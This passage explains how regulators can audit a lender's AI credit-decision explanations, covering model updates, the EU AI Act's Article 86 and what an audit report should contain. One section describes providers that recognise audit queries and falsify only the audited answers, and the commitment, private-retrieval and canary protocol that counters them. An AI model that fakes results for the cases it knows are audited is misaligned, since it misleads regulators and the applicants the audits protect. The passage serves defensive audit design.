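If a new version of the model reverses a share $r$ of the decisions in a region, the local error of an existing rule can rise by at most $r$. A small overall change can still raise the error a lot in one region. If the new version reverses 1% of the decisions on 1,800 validation points, all 18 reversals could lie in a region with 60 points, and the local error there could rise by 30 percentage points. The regulator should therefore ask the lender to run the new version on the old validation inputs and compare the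 decisions region by region. This checks the explanations that customers already have, but explanations of the new version need their own audit.

A change in the mix of applicants is easier to adjust for if the audit recorded errors by group. The regulator can then recalculate each local error with the new group shares, assuming that the new applicants within each group resemble the old ones.

### Providers who recognise the audit

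A provider that knows which answers the auditor will use can falsify only those. Applicant A's explanation failed with 9 disagreements in 60, so three false answers would be enough for it to pass. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found.

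Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that hides the auditor's queries. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The provider labels all of them and cryptographically commits to the labels. The auditor then reads the labels of a random subset through private information retrieval, which keeps the provider from learning which entries the auditor reads. The auditor also includes some "canaries", inputs for which it already knows the model's real output, to catch false labels.

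A provider that wants to cheat now has to falsify labels throughout the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a provider that hides half the difference between two groups in its model's positive predictions. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, hiding half the difference by race would take 156 false labels instead of 39. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the provider would rise from 68% to 90%. On a hate speech dataset, where the smaller language group made up 8% of the candidates, that chance would rise only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

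The protocol was designed for fairness audits. An audit of explanations would also need the lender to commit to explanations for all the candidates before the auditor selects any, because a lender that knows which explanations are under audit can work out which candidates fall in their regions. The calculated detection rates would not apply to such an audit either, because a few false labels in the right regions can reverse several verdicts.

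An auditor who works only with archived decisions can check them against customers' own decision letters. If the lender has altered 1% of its records at random, checking 50 letters would give about a 40% chance of finding at least one false record. Checking about 300 would raise that chance to 95%.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, lets people demand an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. The industry body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's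 creditworthiness count as high-risk.

It is unclear whether loan applicants can use this right yet. Article 86 falls under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, which still stands according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended *Article 113* so that the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027.

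Article 86 sets no error threshold and requires no audit. A low failure rate would be evidence that a lender's explanations are accurate, but it wouldn't establish that they meet the legal standard. For example, a local rule doesn't show whether a loan officer could have overruled the model.

### What an audit report should state

Burger recommends reporting fidelity, the realism of any generated inputs and the stability of the explanations separately, because the right way to combine them depends on the application. For an audit like the regulator's, the report should state:

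- the versions of the model and the explainer, the dates of the decisions, and the population they came from
- what access the auditor had, and whether the validation points were real or generated
- who chose the regions and rules, when they did so, and how the region masses are distributed, so that readers can spot regions that the provider shrank to pass
- the error threshold, the minimum count and the acceptable failure rate, and when the auditor fixed them
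- how many points the auditor used for auditing and for validation
- how many explanations passed, failed and remained undecided, with an interval for the failure rate and bounds that allow for the undecided ones
- the failure rate of constant rules in the same regions, and the median skill
- the failure rate for each group named in advance, with the number of decided explanations behind it
- how often the top feature changed when the provider reran the explainer
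- which sensitive features the auditor tested for hidden use, and how
- how many decisions the auditor checked against independent records, and how many matched
- which changes to the model or population would require a new audit, and the date of the next check
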